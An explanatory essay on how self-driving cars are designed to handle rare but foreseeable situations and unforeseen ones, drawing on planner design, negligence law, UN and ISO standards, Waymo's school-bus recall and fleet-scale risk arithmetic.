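# Designing self-driving cars for rare foreseeable situations and for situations nobody foresaw

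## How a self-driving car chooses what to do

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, do all the driving, with no human driver watching. Such cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week as of February 2026.

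A fleet of self-driving cars travels far enough to meet situations that few drivers see in a lifetime. Some are rare but predictable, such as a police officer waving traffic through a junction against a red light, and engineers can decide beforehand what the car must do. For situations that nobody on the design team thought of, engineers can provide only general guidance, a way for the software to detect that it can't handle the situation, and a safe action to take when that happens. Both kinds of preparation work through the same planning software, which repeatedly picks a path for the next several seconds.

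### The driving task and its limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the law under which the EU approves fully automated vehicles, defines an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire driving task, on a sustained basis, within a stated set of conditions. The task includes steering to stay in a lane and braking for a sudden hazard, which happen over milliseconds, and choosing a lane, judging a gap and overtaking, which happen over seconds. It does not include choosing the destination. A driver-assistance system may also steer and brake, but it relies on a person in the seat to handle whatever the software cannot, while an automated driving system has no such person to rely on.

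A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which engineers have designed it to drive. Waymo's is among the broadest. In its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which California's regulators published in August, the company says its domain includes every type of road in a mapped area, from freeways to car parks, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has accumulated widely on the road. Waymo can also tighten the limits from day to day, for instance around certain road features or in certain weather.

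Other companies have worked within much narrower bounds. An older edition of the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, with entries from March 2024, lists the Chinese company WeRide as limited to daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, at up to 50 miles an hour and in weather not much worse than light rain. Zoox, which Amazon owns, could drive at night, but only at up to 40 or 45 miles an hour, depending on the city.

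Regulators increasingly want manufacturers to document these limits. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft regulations require manufacturers to describe the geography, roads, weather and lighting they have designed for, and the traffic and other road users they expect, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

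Limits of this kind can keep a car away from certain places and weather, but they are much less effective at keeping it away from events. A burning car, a street parade or a police officer with a whistle can turn up on a permitted road on a clear afternoon, so a system that stays within its stated domain still has to deal with them.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the car is travelling along a two-way city street at 30 miles an hour. A delivery van is double-parked in its lane, and another car is coming the other way.

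The car first has to sense its surroundings. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the van and the width of the gap beside it. Cameras detect things lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures how fast the oncoming car is approaching, and it still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo also uses a detailed stored map as one more input alongside the sensors. Since the map already shows the lanes and kerbs, the onboard computer can use its processing power for whatever is moving or has changed.

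The software then turns these measurements into objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's current design, in which one part of a large neural network merges the camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a set of objects and information about what they are. These labels affect what the car should do next. Going round the van makes sense if the software classes it as parked. If the software instead classes it as waiting in a queue, it makes sense to stop behind it, and the car may sit there until the delivery is finished.

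The car next predicts how other road users will move, because it has to plan its path around where they will be. The oncoming car will probably hold its speed, and the van's door might open. Someone might also step out from in front of the van, though no sensor can yet tell whether anyone is there.

The motion planner then chooses the car's path and speed. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner as software that takes in the road ahead, the signals, the other road users and the areas it cannot see, and computes a trajectory for about the next ten seconds. At 30 miles an hour, that covers roughly 134 metres of road. The planner then works out the steering, braking and acceleration needed to follow the trajectory. The cycle repeats as new sensor readings arrive.

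### Constraints and costs

Many trajectories would get the car down the street, so the planner needs a way to rank them. Modern planners use some form of optimisation, and D'Amato and colleagues distinguish two ways for a designer to express what the car should do. A hard constraint is a condition that a path must meet, such as avoiding a collision or obeying a traffic law. A cost is a quantity the planner tries to keep small, such as harsh acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch). In symbols, the planner looks for the path *p* that

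minimises *w*₁*c*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*p*) + …, subject to *g*₁(*p*) ≤ 0, *g*₂(*p*) ≤ 0, …

Each *c* is a cost, each *w* is a weight that sets how much that cost matters, and each *g* is a constraint that the path breaks when *g* is positive.

Some invented numbers for the double-parked van show how the two differ. In this example, the total penalty is the delay in seconds plus twice a score for hard braking.

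| Candidate path | Delay | Braking score | Total cost | Breaks a constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out at once | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes: predicted collision with the oncoming car |
| Brake gently, wait, then pass | 6 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Brake late and hard, wait, then pass | 5 | 4 | 13 | No |

Pulling out at once has by far the lowest cost, but the planner discards it because no saving in time or comfort can make up for breaking a constraint. It chooses gentle braking instead. If the designer had entered a collision as a cost of 5 rather than as a constraint, pulling out would total 6, less than the 8 for waiting, and the planner would steer into the oncoming car. A larger penalty would fix this example, but the designer would still have to be sure that no combination of savings could exceed it.

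Constraints can also be too strict. Traffic law in many places forbids crossing into the opposing lane except to get round a hazard or obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues allow a designer to program the car to count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, so that it may cross when that is reasonably safe. If a designer instead wrote the law as "never cross the centre line", both waiting options in the table would be ruled out, since each ends with the car passing the van, and the car would stay behind the van until the van moved. If every available path breaks some constraint, the optimisation has no solution until somebody decides which constraint to relax.

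### Hand-written and learned planners

In a hand-written planner, engineers choose the constraints, the costs and the weights themselves. Anyone with the code can find out why the planner chose one path over another. If the car handles a situation badly because nobody thought of it, an engineer can add a term or condition for it.

A learned planner is a neural network that produces a path from sensor data, or from the objects that an earlier stage has extracted. Engineers train the network by showing it a very large number of examples of driving, or by letting it drive in a simulator that rewards good actions and penalises bad ones. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output improves. The planner learns to go round a double-parked van from the many examples in its training data, rather than from a line of code that defines the van as an obstruction. To change what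 the planner does in a rare situation, engineers add examples or alter the rewards, train it again, and then test whether its behaviour has changed. It is hard to know how well the retrained planner will handle situations unlike its training data.

The purest version of this approach turns raw camera pixels into steering commands, with nothing in between that a person could inspect. Waymo rejects it, arguing that engineers cannot easily tell how such a system reaches a decision. It also rejects the older practice of building a separate module for each job, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, which it found impossible to maintain at scale. Waymo instead trains its large model end to end, so that training can use errors in the final path to correct every earlier stage, but keeps objects and road layout as explicit intermediate results that other software can check.

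A separate validation layer on board then checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that fails. This keeps the older division of labour between proposing paths and rejecting them. The layer works much like a set of hard constraints, but the company says it is itself AI-based and draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not simply a list of hand-written prohibitions. Both posts are the company's descriptions of its own product, and neither reports how often the layer blocks a path or how often it misses a bad one.

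Waymo's design also includes a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which can help in strange situations by detecting meaning that the scene's geometry doesn't capture. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a path past the flames could satisfy every constraint on collisions and lane boundaries and incur only a small penalty. The vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. According to Waymo, such models are too slow to control the car in real time and too weak at judging space, so this one only sends hints to the faster system that drives the car.

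### When the car cannot continue

If the system finds no acceptable way to continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition. The European Commission defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, though a stopped car can also be a hazard. Waymo says it designed its cars to be able to reach this state whenever conditions fall outside their operating limits.

Remote assistance is advice or approval that a person in an operations centre sends to the car. At Waymo, the car's software first sends a request, and it can use or reject the answer. Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, or one for roughly every 43 cars, so the arrangement depends on most cars needing no help most of the time.

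### Two design tasks

Engineers cannot list everything that might happen inside the operational design domain and decide in advance what the car should do in each case. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from Austrian and German research institutes and engineering firms, gives two reasons.

To write a specification, engineers must decide what is relevant to the car and what is not. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every specification leaves something out. Even for motorways, where the usual conditions and traffic behaviour are well known, a team might overlook cyclists or pedestrians because the law bans them there. Even in a perfectly described domain, there are far more combinations of weather, road layout and other people's behaviour than anyone can test, so testing concentrates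 on typical scenarios and leaves out some possible ones.

The argument is right that a finite list cannot cover every situation a car might meet. But it does not establish how much a list leaves out or how often a car will meet a situation that is not on it, and both have to be measured. The motorway cyclist is also an odd example, because a competent designer could have named it in advance, which makes it foreseeable. A team could have caught some of the situations it misses by working harder on the list.

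Designers have two tasks. For situations they can name, they write down in advance the facts that identify the situation and what the car must do, then test whether the car does it. For example, an engineer can put a person in a police uniform at a closed test junction, show the car a red light, and see what happens. Designers must also give the system guidance that still works in situations nobody has described beforehand. Evidence that this guidance works is bound to be more indirect, because no one can stage a test of a situation that no one has thought of.

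The tasks call for different kinds of instruction. A rule specifies in advance when it applies and what action it requires. An absolute speed limit of 30, for example, forbids driving faster than 30 wherever it is posted. A principle is a general standard that someone must apply to the facts when they arise. D'Amato and colleagues quote one from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that American states adapt, which forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions". On a dry, empty street, the rule and the principle may permit the same speed. In dense fog, the principle requires a speed below the posted 30. It also covers a road strewn with fallen fruit, which no speed sign mentions.

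A planner, however, requires a number, as D'Amato and colleagues point out about following distance. The same code also requires this distance to be reasonable and prudent, and an engineer must turn that standard into a value the car can maintain. If the engineer fixes a formula beforehand, the principle becomes a rule that is right only for the conditions the engineer had in mind. If the software works out the distance on the road, the principle can still apply to conditions the engineer did not consider, but the distance will be right only if the software correctly interprets what is in front of the car.

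## When a situation counts as foreseeable

A mattress in a freeway lane is rare enough that most drivers go years without seeing one. It is still foreseeable, because people tie mattresses badly to car roofs and a competent designer could have predicted that some would fall off. Whether a particular team foresaw it depends on whether the team included it in its written scenarios, not on how easily the team could have thought of it.

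"Preventable" describes a collision rather than a situation. A car travelling at 65 miles an hour can brake or change lanes to avoid a mattress on the road if it has a clear view of it from 150 metres away. If the mattress falls off a truck five metres ahead, the car reaches it in less than a fifth of a second, and no driver could avoid it. Both situations are foreseeable, but only the first collision is preventable.

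The industry's phrase "edge case" can mean a situation that seldom happens, one the team hadn't thought of, or one nobody could have thought of, and only the last comes close to excusing a team for not preparing for it.

### Foreseeability in the law of negligence

In countries whose law descends from England's, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Lord Atkin gave the classic statement of this duty in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), when he held that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that they can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure those whom their conduct affects. The test is objective. A court considers what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, so it is no defence for a manufacturer to prove that its engineers never thought of the danger.

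A foreseeable risk can be small enough that ignoring it is not negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit out of a ground struck a woman in the road. Players had hit balls that far about six times in thirty years, so the club could foresee the accident, but the House of Lords decided that the chance of injury was too slight to make the club liable. The Privy Council qualified this in the second *Wagon Mound* case (1967), holding that a reasonable person does not neglect even a slight risk without a valid reason. In that case, a ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour. The risk of the oil catching fire was slight, but the ship's engineer could have stopped the leak at no cost.

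A defendant can also be liable without foreseeing the details of an accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords still found for the boy, because burns from an unguarded lamp were foreseeable. This suggests that a self-driving car developer who could foresee people walking in the road could not escape liability by arguing that it did not foresee a person in a dinosaur costume.

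American product law considers both whether a risk was foreseeable and whether it could have been avoided. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

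Vehicle regulators use similar words for a different purpose, to decide whether a car may go on sale. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. These do all the driving for part of a journey, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The original text capped their speed at 60 kilometres an hour, according to the copy held by MarkLines, an automotive information service. Clause 5.1.1, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, provides that "the activated system shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

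Because of the "and", the ban covers only collisions that are both foreseeable and preventable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that this wording implies some risk will remain. But the clause also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This requirement does not mention foreseeability, so on its plain wording, a car that detects a strange object in good time has to avoid hitting it, even if nobody could have predicted the object.

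The regulation does not put a number on "reasonably foreseeable". In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) warn that developers and approval authorities may therefore disagree. They propose counting a scenario as reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of meeting it on the road, which both groups could calculate, is above a chosen threshold.

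Their method starts from a category of scenario, such as another car cutting in. Engineers count how often cut-ins occur per hour in recorded driving, and measure features of each, such as the gap and the speed difference. They then look for the range of values that the car must handle, so that

*n* × (1 − *P*) = *ε*

Here *n* is the expected number of cut-ins per hour, *P* is the probability that a cut-in falls inside the range, and *ε* is the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that cut-ins happen twice an hour and the threshold is one event per 10,000 hours. Then 1 − *P* must be 0.00005, so the car has to handle all but the most extreme one in 20,000 cut-ins. Some earlier studies set the range to cover a fixed share of cases, for example 99%. At two cut-ins an hour, a 99% range would leave out one every 50 hours.

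Whether a situation counts as foreseeable depends on the far end of the distribution, where there is the least data. De Gelder and Op den Camp offer two ways to estimate it. One is to fit a smooth curve to all the recorded cases without assuming its shape in advance. The other is to take only the cases beyond a high cut-off and fit a curve based on the statistical theory of extremes. They acknowledge that both methods have drawbacks.

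This is a sensible way to decide how violent a cut-in the car must survive, but it has two weaknesses as a definition of foreseeability. First, it depends on frequency, so an event anyone could name becomes "unforeseeable" once it is rare enough, and an event that is rare for one car may be routine for a fleet. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in late 2025. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, something that happens once in 10,000 hours would happen to them ten times a week. Second, the method can only measure kinds of events that someone has already thought of. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, Waymo's engineers also construct scenarios for their safety evaluations that may never have appeared in their driving data, and treat them as reasonably foreseeable.

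The regulation counts a crash as "preventable" if a simulated skilled and attentive human driver avoids it in the same scenario, and the automated system must then avoid it too. In the regulation's method, each scenario ends either in a crash or without one. De Gelder and Op den Camp add random variation and run each scenario many times to estimate the probability of a crash. With either method, the result depends on how the scenario is described. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation covers three types of scenario and assumes a specific set of parameters for each without examining that choice.

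The phrase seems likely to be used beyond lane keeping. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, reports that the global rules of June 2026 also use it, with a competent human driver as the benchmark.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

In law and regulation, foreseeability depends on what a designer ought to have thought of. The car industry's main standard on the subject, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), instead sorts situations by what the designers actually know. The International Organization for Standardization published it in June 2022.

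An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software fault that makes the car depart from its design. A car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed. ISO 21448 calls the cause a functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in what engineers specified or in what the system can do. A draft of that standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

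An insufficiency may do no harm for years until the car meets a triggering condition, the specific feature of a scenario that makes the insufficiency cause dangerous behaviour. If the specification omits a certain sign, the trigger is meeting that sign. If a camera works poorly in glare, the trigger might be a low sun over a wet road. Engineers can either correct the insufficiency or keep the car away from the trigger, for instance by not letting it drive into the sun at dusk.

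The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: tests show that the car stays stopped for a school bus | Area 2: engineers know that the car sometimes sets off too early, and have yet to fix it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has considered a carnival float, but the car would pass it safely as a slow vehicle | Area 3: the car sometimes sets off too early, and nobody has noticed |

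Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. They shrink Area 2 by changing the design, restricting where the car drives, or testing to show that the risk is tolerable. They shrink Area 3 by finding the scenarios in it through long road trials, simulation and monitoring of cars in service. A scenario discovered this way normally moves into Area 2 before it reaches Area 1, so if a company searches well, its list of known hazards will grow for a while.

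*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that rarity counts for less under ISO 21448 than under ISO 26262. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by the severity of the possible harm, the difficulty of controlling it and the probability of the situation. A life-threatening hazard that a driver can hardly control is rated D, the strictest level, if the situation is highly probable, but A if it is very improbable. The initial screening under ISO 21448 considers only severity and controllability, so engineers cannot discard a hazard at that stage for being rare. Companies consider frequency later, when they decide how much risk is acceptable, for instance one accident per given number of kilometres.

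"Unknown" in this scheme covers both hazards nobody could have imagined and hazards a careless team overlooked. Grouping them makes sense for engineering because the search is the same for both, but placing a scenario in Area 3 therefore does not establish whether anyone was at fault. The areas also depend on the car as much as on the road, so a new software release can move a scenario from Area 1 to Area 3 even if the road stays the same.

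### The dispute over "edge cases"

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless systems about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He wrote that the inability to handle such situations "represents a functional insufficiency" and added, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

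The letter sets no deadline for companies to fix the problem. Its only deadline is for NHTSA to schedule meetings with developers "by month's end". Fischer (2026) writes in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, a law firm's commentary, that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard.

Morrison used the engineers' term but rejected their usual excuse. His evidence is thin, because the letter mentions "multiple instances" without a count or a rate, but his conclusion doesn't depend on either. Fire engines would be foreseeable even if they were rare, and vehicle regulators had foreseen them years before. A UN working party preparing amendments for a vote in March 2021 agreed that lane-keeping systems should in principle detect approaching emergency vehicles, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces.

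On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a school bus that had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing near the children, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, used the disputed phrase at a conference that autumn, calling the incident an "edge case" for a robotaxi, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

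The label fits a stopped school bus poorly. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that all 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News for *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the company's cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Mawakana may have been referring to the awkward approach from the side, or to how seldom the cars failed. The label could fairly describe that manoeuvre or the failure rate, but a low failure rate does not make the situation hard to foresee.

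In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software over a problem it had missed. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had instructions to stop for school buses and a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

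Waymo had foreseen the bus and had specified roughly the right response. It had not foreseen that a new prediction method would make two sensible instructions conflict. In ISO's terms, the insufficiency lay in how the system ranked the two instructions, and the triggering condition was an ordinary stop. It is more reasonable to call this interaction an edge case than to call the bus one. Even so, a team that changes how a car predicts other traffic can foresee that the change might disrupt how the car behaves around buses, and can repeat the bus tests before release. The filing does not list the tests Waymo ran.

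Engineers identified the fault in October and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November so that a car would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. But by 1 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, at least one of them after the update.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with flashing red lights. Its software detected that it was uncertain and sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A person in Michigan wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed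 the same bus. ISO 21448 also covers remote advice that can create a hazard.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and the January case suggests that they may not all share the original fault. They all count as foreseen, because Waymo had already changed its software to deal with stopped school buses.

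### Testing the excuse

People who use "edge case" as an excuse argue that nobody could have planned for the situation because it was unusual, and that the designer is therefore not at fault.

Whether a situation is unusual depends on how one describes it. The event with the bus in Atlanta was unique in its exact side street, angle and children, as every event on a road is in enough detail, but it was also a school bus letting children off, which happens every school day. The useful description is the broadest one that still determines what the car must do. The angle of approach might affect how well the car detects the stop arm, so it belongs in a test, but the car must stay put whatever the angle. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the court similarly held that it was enough for the kind of accident to be foreseeable.

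A rare situation can still be foreseeable. People plan for rare events such as tunnel fires and aircraft landing on water. The quickest check is whether anybody had written about the situation before the car went on the road, for example in a traffic code, a drivers' handbook, a crash report or another company's recall. If somebody had, a competent designer could have foreseen it too. The claim of surprise is stronger when no such document exists, but it is still unproven, because a design team could have imagined a combination of familiar elements that nobody had recorded.

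A designer can be at fault even when nobody could have planned for the specific event. Designers who cannot name the next surprise can still predict that there will be one, and can give the car a cautious way to respond to objects and events it does not recognise. If the car speeds up towards something its software cannot identify, the fault lies in the lack of such a response, whatever the object was. Pushed too far, this argument would make designers answerable for every accident, because every accident is foreseeable as "something going wrong". The legal standard of reasonable care limits their duty to providing a sensible general response, even though such a response will sometimes fail.

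Designers have better defences. They can show that a skilled and attentive driver would have crashed too, as with the mattress that lands five metres ahead. They can also argue, as the cricket club did, that the risk was too slight to justify the precaution. That defence is weaker when the precaution is cheap, as a software change often is. But a software change can also introduce risks, as the school-bus recall shows. A designer who uses either defence accepts that the situation was foreseeable and defends what they did about it.

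### Four harder cases

A stopped school bus is common, written into law and easy to stage on a test track, so the car needs a rule for it. The hard part is making sure the car follows that rule when another instruction conflicts with it.

**A lit firework in the road** is rare on most nights but fairly common on a few, such as the Fourth of July and New Year's Eve, so a designer can foresee both the object and the date. To a car's sensors it may resemble a road flare, which Morrison included among the basic signals that driverless cars must recognise. The car needs to respond differently to each, because a flare may mean that the police have closed the lane for hours, while a firework burns out in about a minute and the people near it may run into the road. If someone throws a firework under a moving car, the car may be unable to avoid running over it, but the designer can still decide what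 the car does next.

A tsunami is foreseeable even on a coast where one may strike only once in several centuries, which would put it below almost any threshold of events per hour. Governments publish maps of the areas at risk, run warning systems and signpost evacuation routes. A company operating in such an area can decide beforehand that, after a warning, its cars will start no new trips towards the sea and will take any passengers inland. The usual fallback, stopping in a safe place, could leave passengers in the path of the water or block the road for everyone else. Ordinary storms also pose part of this problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Some of the harm from a tsunami is foreseeable but not preventable, because no design can guarantee saving a car that the wave has already reached.

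**A vehicle type invented after the car was built** comes closest to being unforeseeable. An engineer working in 2015 could hardly have described the rental electric scooters that spread through American cities a few years later, ridden by standing adults at 15 miles an hour, sometimes on the pavement. But the engineer could have predicted that new kinds of vehicle would appear, and designed the software to keep the car away from any moving object, including one it could not classify.

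A situation that was unforeseeable when the car was designed can also become foreseeable later. A self-driving car receives new software throughout its life, so once the scooters are on sale, or at the latest once the fleet has encountered a few, the developer can describe them and test for them. UN Regulation 157 requires manufacturers of lane-keeping systems to run a process for managing safety over the system's lifetime, and ISO 21448 calls for monitoring in service. A developer might fairly say in the first month that nobody could have known about the scooter, but that would be hard to defend a year later.

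## Why rare situations still need a planned response

There are four reasons to prepare a self-driving car for a rare situation that its designer can foresee. A fleet often meets events that a single driver might meet once in a lifetime. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so one mistake can repeat in thousands of cars. An event's rarity doesn't make it less harmful when it happens. And a designer has months to work out a response that a surprised driver would have to choose in seconds.

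### How often a fleet meets a rare event

Suppose an event happens once in every million miles of driving. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 77 years. If such events happen at random, about half of all drivers would drive for fifty years without meeting one.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million driverless miles a week. A fleet driving that much would encounter an event that happens once every million miles about four times a week.

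| The event happens once in | One driver meets it | Waymo's fleet meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | once in 77 years | 4 times a week |
| 10 million miles | once in 770 years | 21 times a year |
| 100 million miles | once in 7,700 years | twice a year |
| 1 billion miles | once in 77,000 years | once in 5 years |

The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely on every mile, which is seldom true. Floods cluster in certain places and seasons, and Waymo's cars drive in the same few cities, so the real figure for a particular event could be many times higher or lower. But more driving brings more incidents, even when the cars improve. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet there grew, while the rate per million miles fell.

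A fleet needs planned responses to rare events because one company decides how all its cars respond. A driver has little reason to spend a week preparing for a once-in-a-million-miles event they will probably never see, but if Waymo spends that week, it can use the result four times a week from then on. High mileage alone doesn't explain the need for a plan, since human drivers as a group meet rare events far more often than Waymo does. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so a once-in-a-million-miles event happens to one of them more than 60,000 times a week.

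### One mistake in thousands of cars

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 2% chance of misjudging a junction where a power cut has turned off the traffic lights. On average 20 will get it wrong, and it is extremely unlikely that more than 40 will. Now suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, and in each power cut there is a 2% chance that the software gets every junction wrong. The average is still 20, but all 1,000 cars fail together in about one power cut in 50, and none fail in the others. A city can cope with 20 stranded cars much more easily than with 1,000.

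A real fleet falls between these extremes, because cars with identical software still arrive from different directions and in different traffic. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who points out that even if 98% of the cars respond correctly, a fleet of 1,000 still has many cars in trouble at once. He adds that computer drivers lack the independence that people take for granted in human drivers.

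One software release spread Waymo's school-bus fault to its whole fleet. More recently, three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Because a company's self-driving cars share software, the company can work out the right response to a rare situation once and install it in every car, whereas human drivers have to learn it individually. This strengthens the case for planning, provided the company tests the new response against the old ones before release.

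### Harm and frequency

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that risk matters more than frequency when lives are at stake. Risk is how often something happens multiplied by how much harm it does. Suppose a car scrapes a kerb once in 10,000 miles, at a cost of $200, or 2 cents a mile. If a rare failure kills someone once in 100 million miles, and a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, that failure costs 10 cents a mile. This is five times as much as the scrape, although the scrape is 10,000 times as common.

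If the fatal failure happened only once in 10 billion miles, it would cost a tenth of a cent a mile and matter less than the scrapes. So rarity reduces an event's share of the total risk, even though it doesn't reduce the harm when the event happens. Designers should rank situations by frequency and severity together, and some rare situations will rank near the bottom. Koopman also warns against scoring severity by the actual outcome. A failure that could easily have killed a passenger is still severe if the car happened to be empty.

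### Time to decide

A driver going 40 miles an hour who notices deep water 60 metres ahead reaches it in a little over three seconds. In that time the driver has to judge the depth, check the mirror and choose between braking and turning. Negligence law makes some allowance for people who choose badly in a sudden emergency they did not create. A designer who made the same choice at a desk months earlier could not expect that allowance, because the designer could have studied crash records, asked the fire service and compared several responses in simulation.

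Unlike a driver, a designer has to plan the car's response without seeing the situation. Koopman gives the example of a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person is probably a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is probably directing traffic at roadworks, and the car should stay stopped until they turn the sign round. A driver usually sees the difference at once. A designer has time to deliberate, but that helps only if they think of such distinctions in advance. They then have to find features by which the software can tell the two scenes apart.

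### The heavy tail of surprises

A company may not be able to skip most of this planning by driving and fixing whatever goes wrong, because the remaining risk may not shrink towards zero. Koopman's "heavy tail" argument explains why. A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare members together make up a large share of the total. Surprises on the road would have a heavy tail if they came in a vast number of kinds, each extremely rare.

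In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test the car for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

| | A few kinds of surprise | Very many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind happens once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen in testing | practically all | about 1% |
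| Miles between surprises after the fixes | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

With 100 kinds, the testing makes the car almost free of surprises. With 100,000 kinds, the same effort improves it by 1%.

The general calculation is short. If kind *i* happens λᵢ times per mile, the chance that *T* miles of testing miss it is e^(−λᵢ*T*). The rate of surprises that remains after perfect fixes is therefore

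λ₁e^(−λ₁*T*) + λ₂e^(−λ₂*T*) + …

Early progress can mislead in a mixture of the two worlds. Suppose half the initial risk comes from 50 more common kinds of situation and half from 50,000 much rarer ones, with the same rates as in the table. The first billion miles of testing raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 2.02 million, but the second billion raises it only to 2.04 million. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take almost five years to drive each billion.

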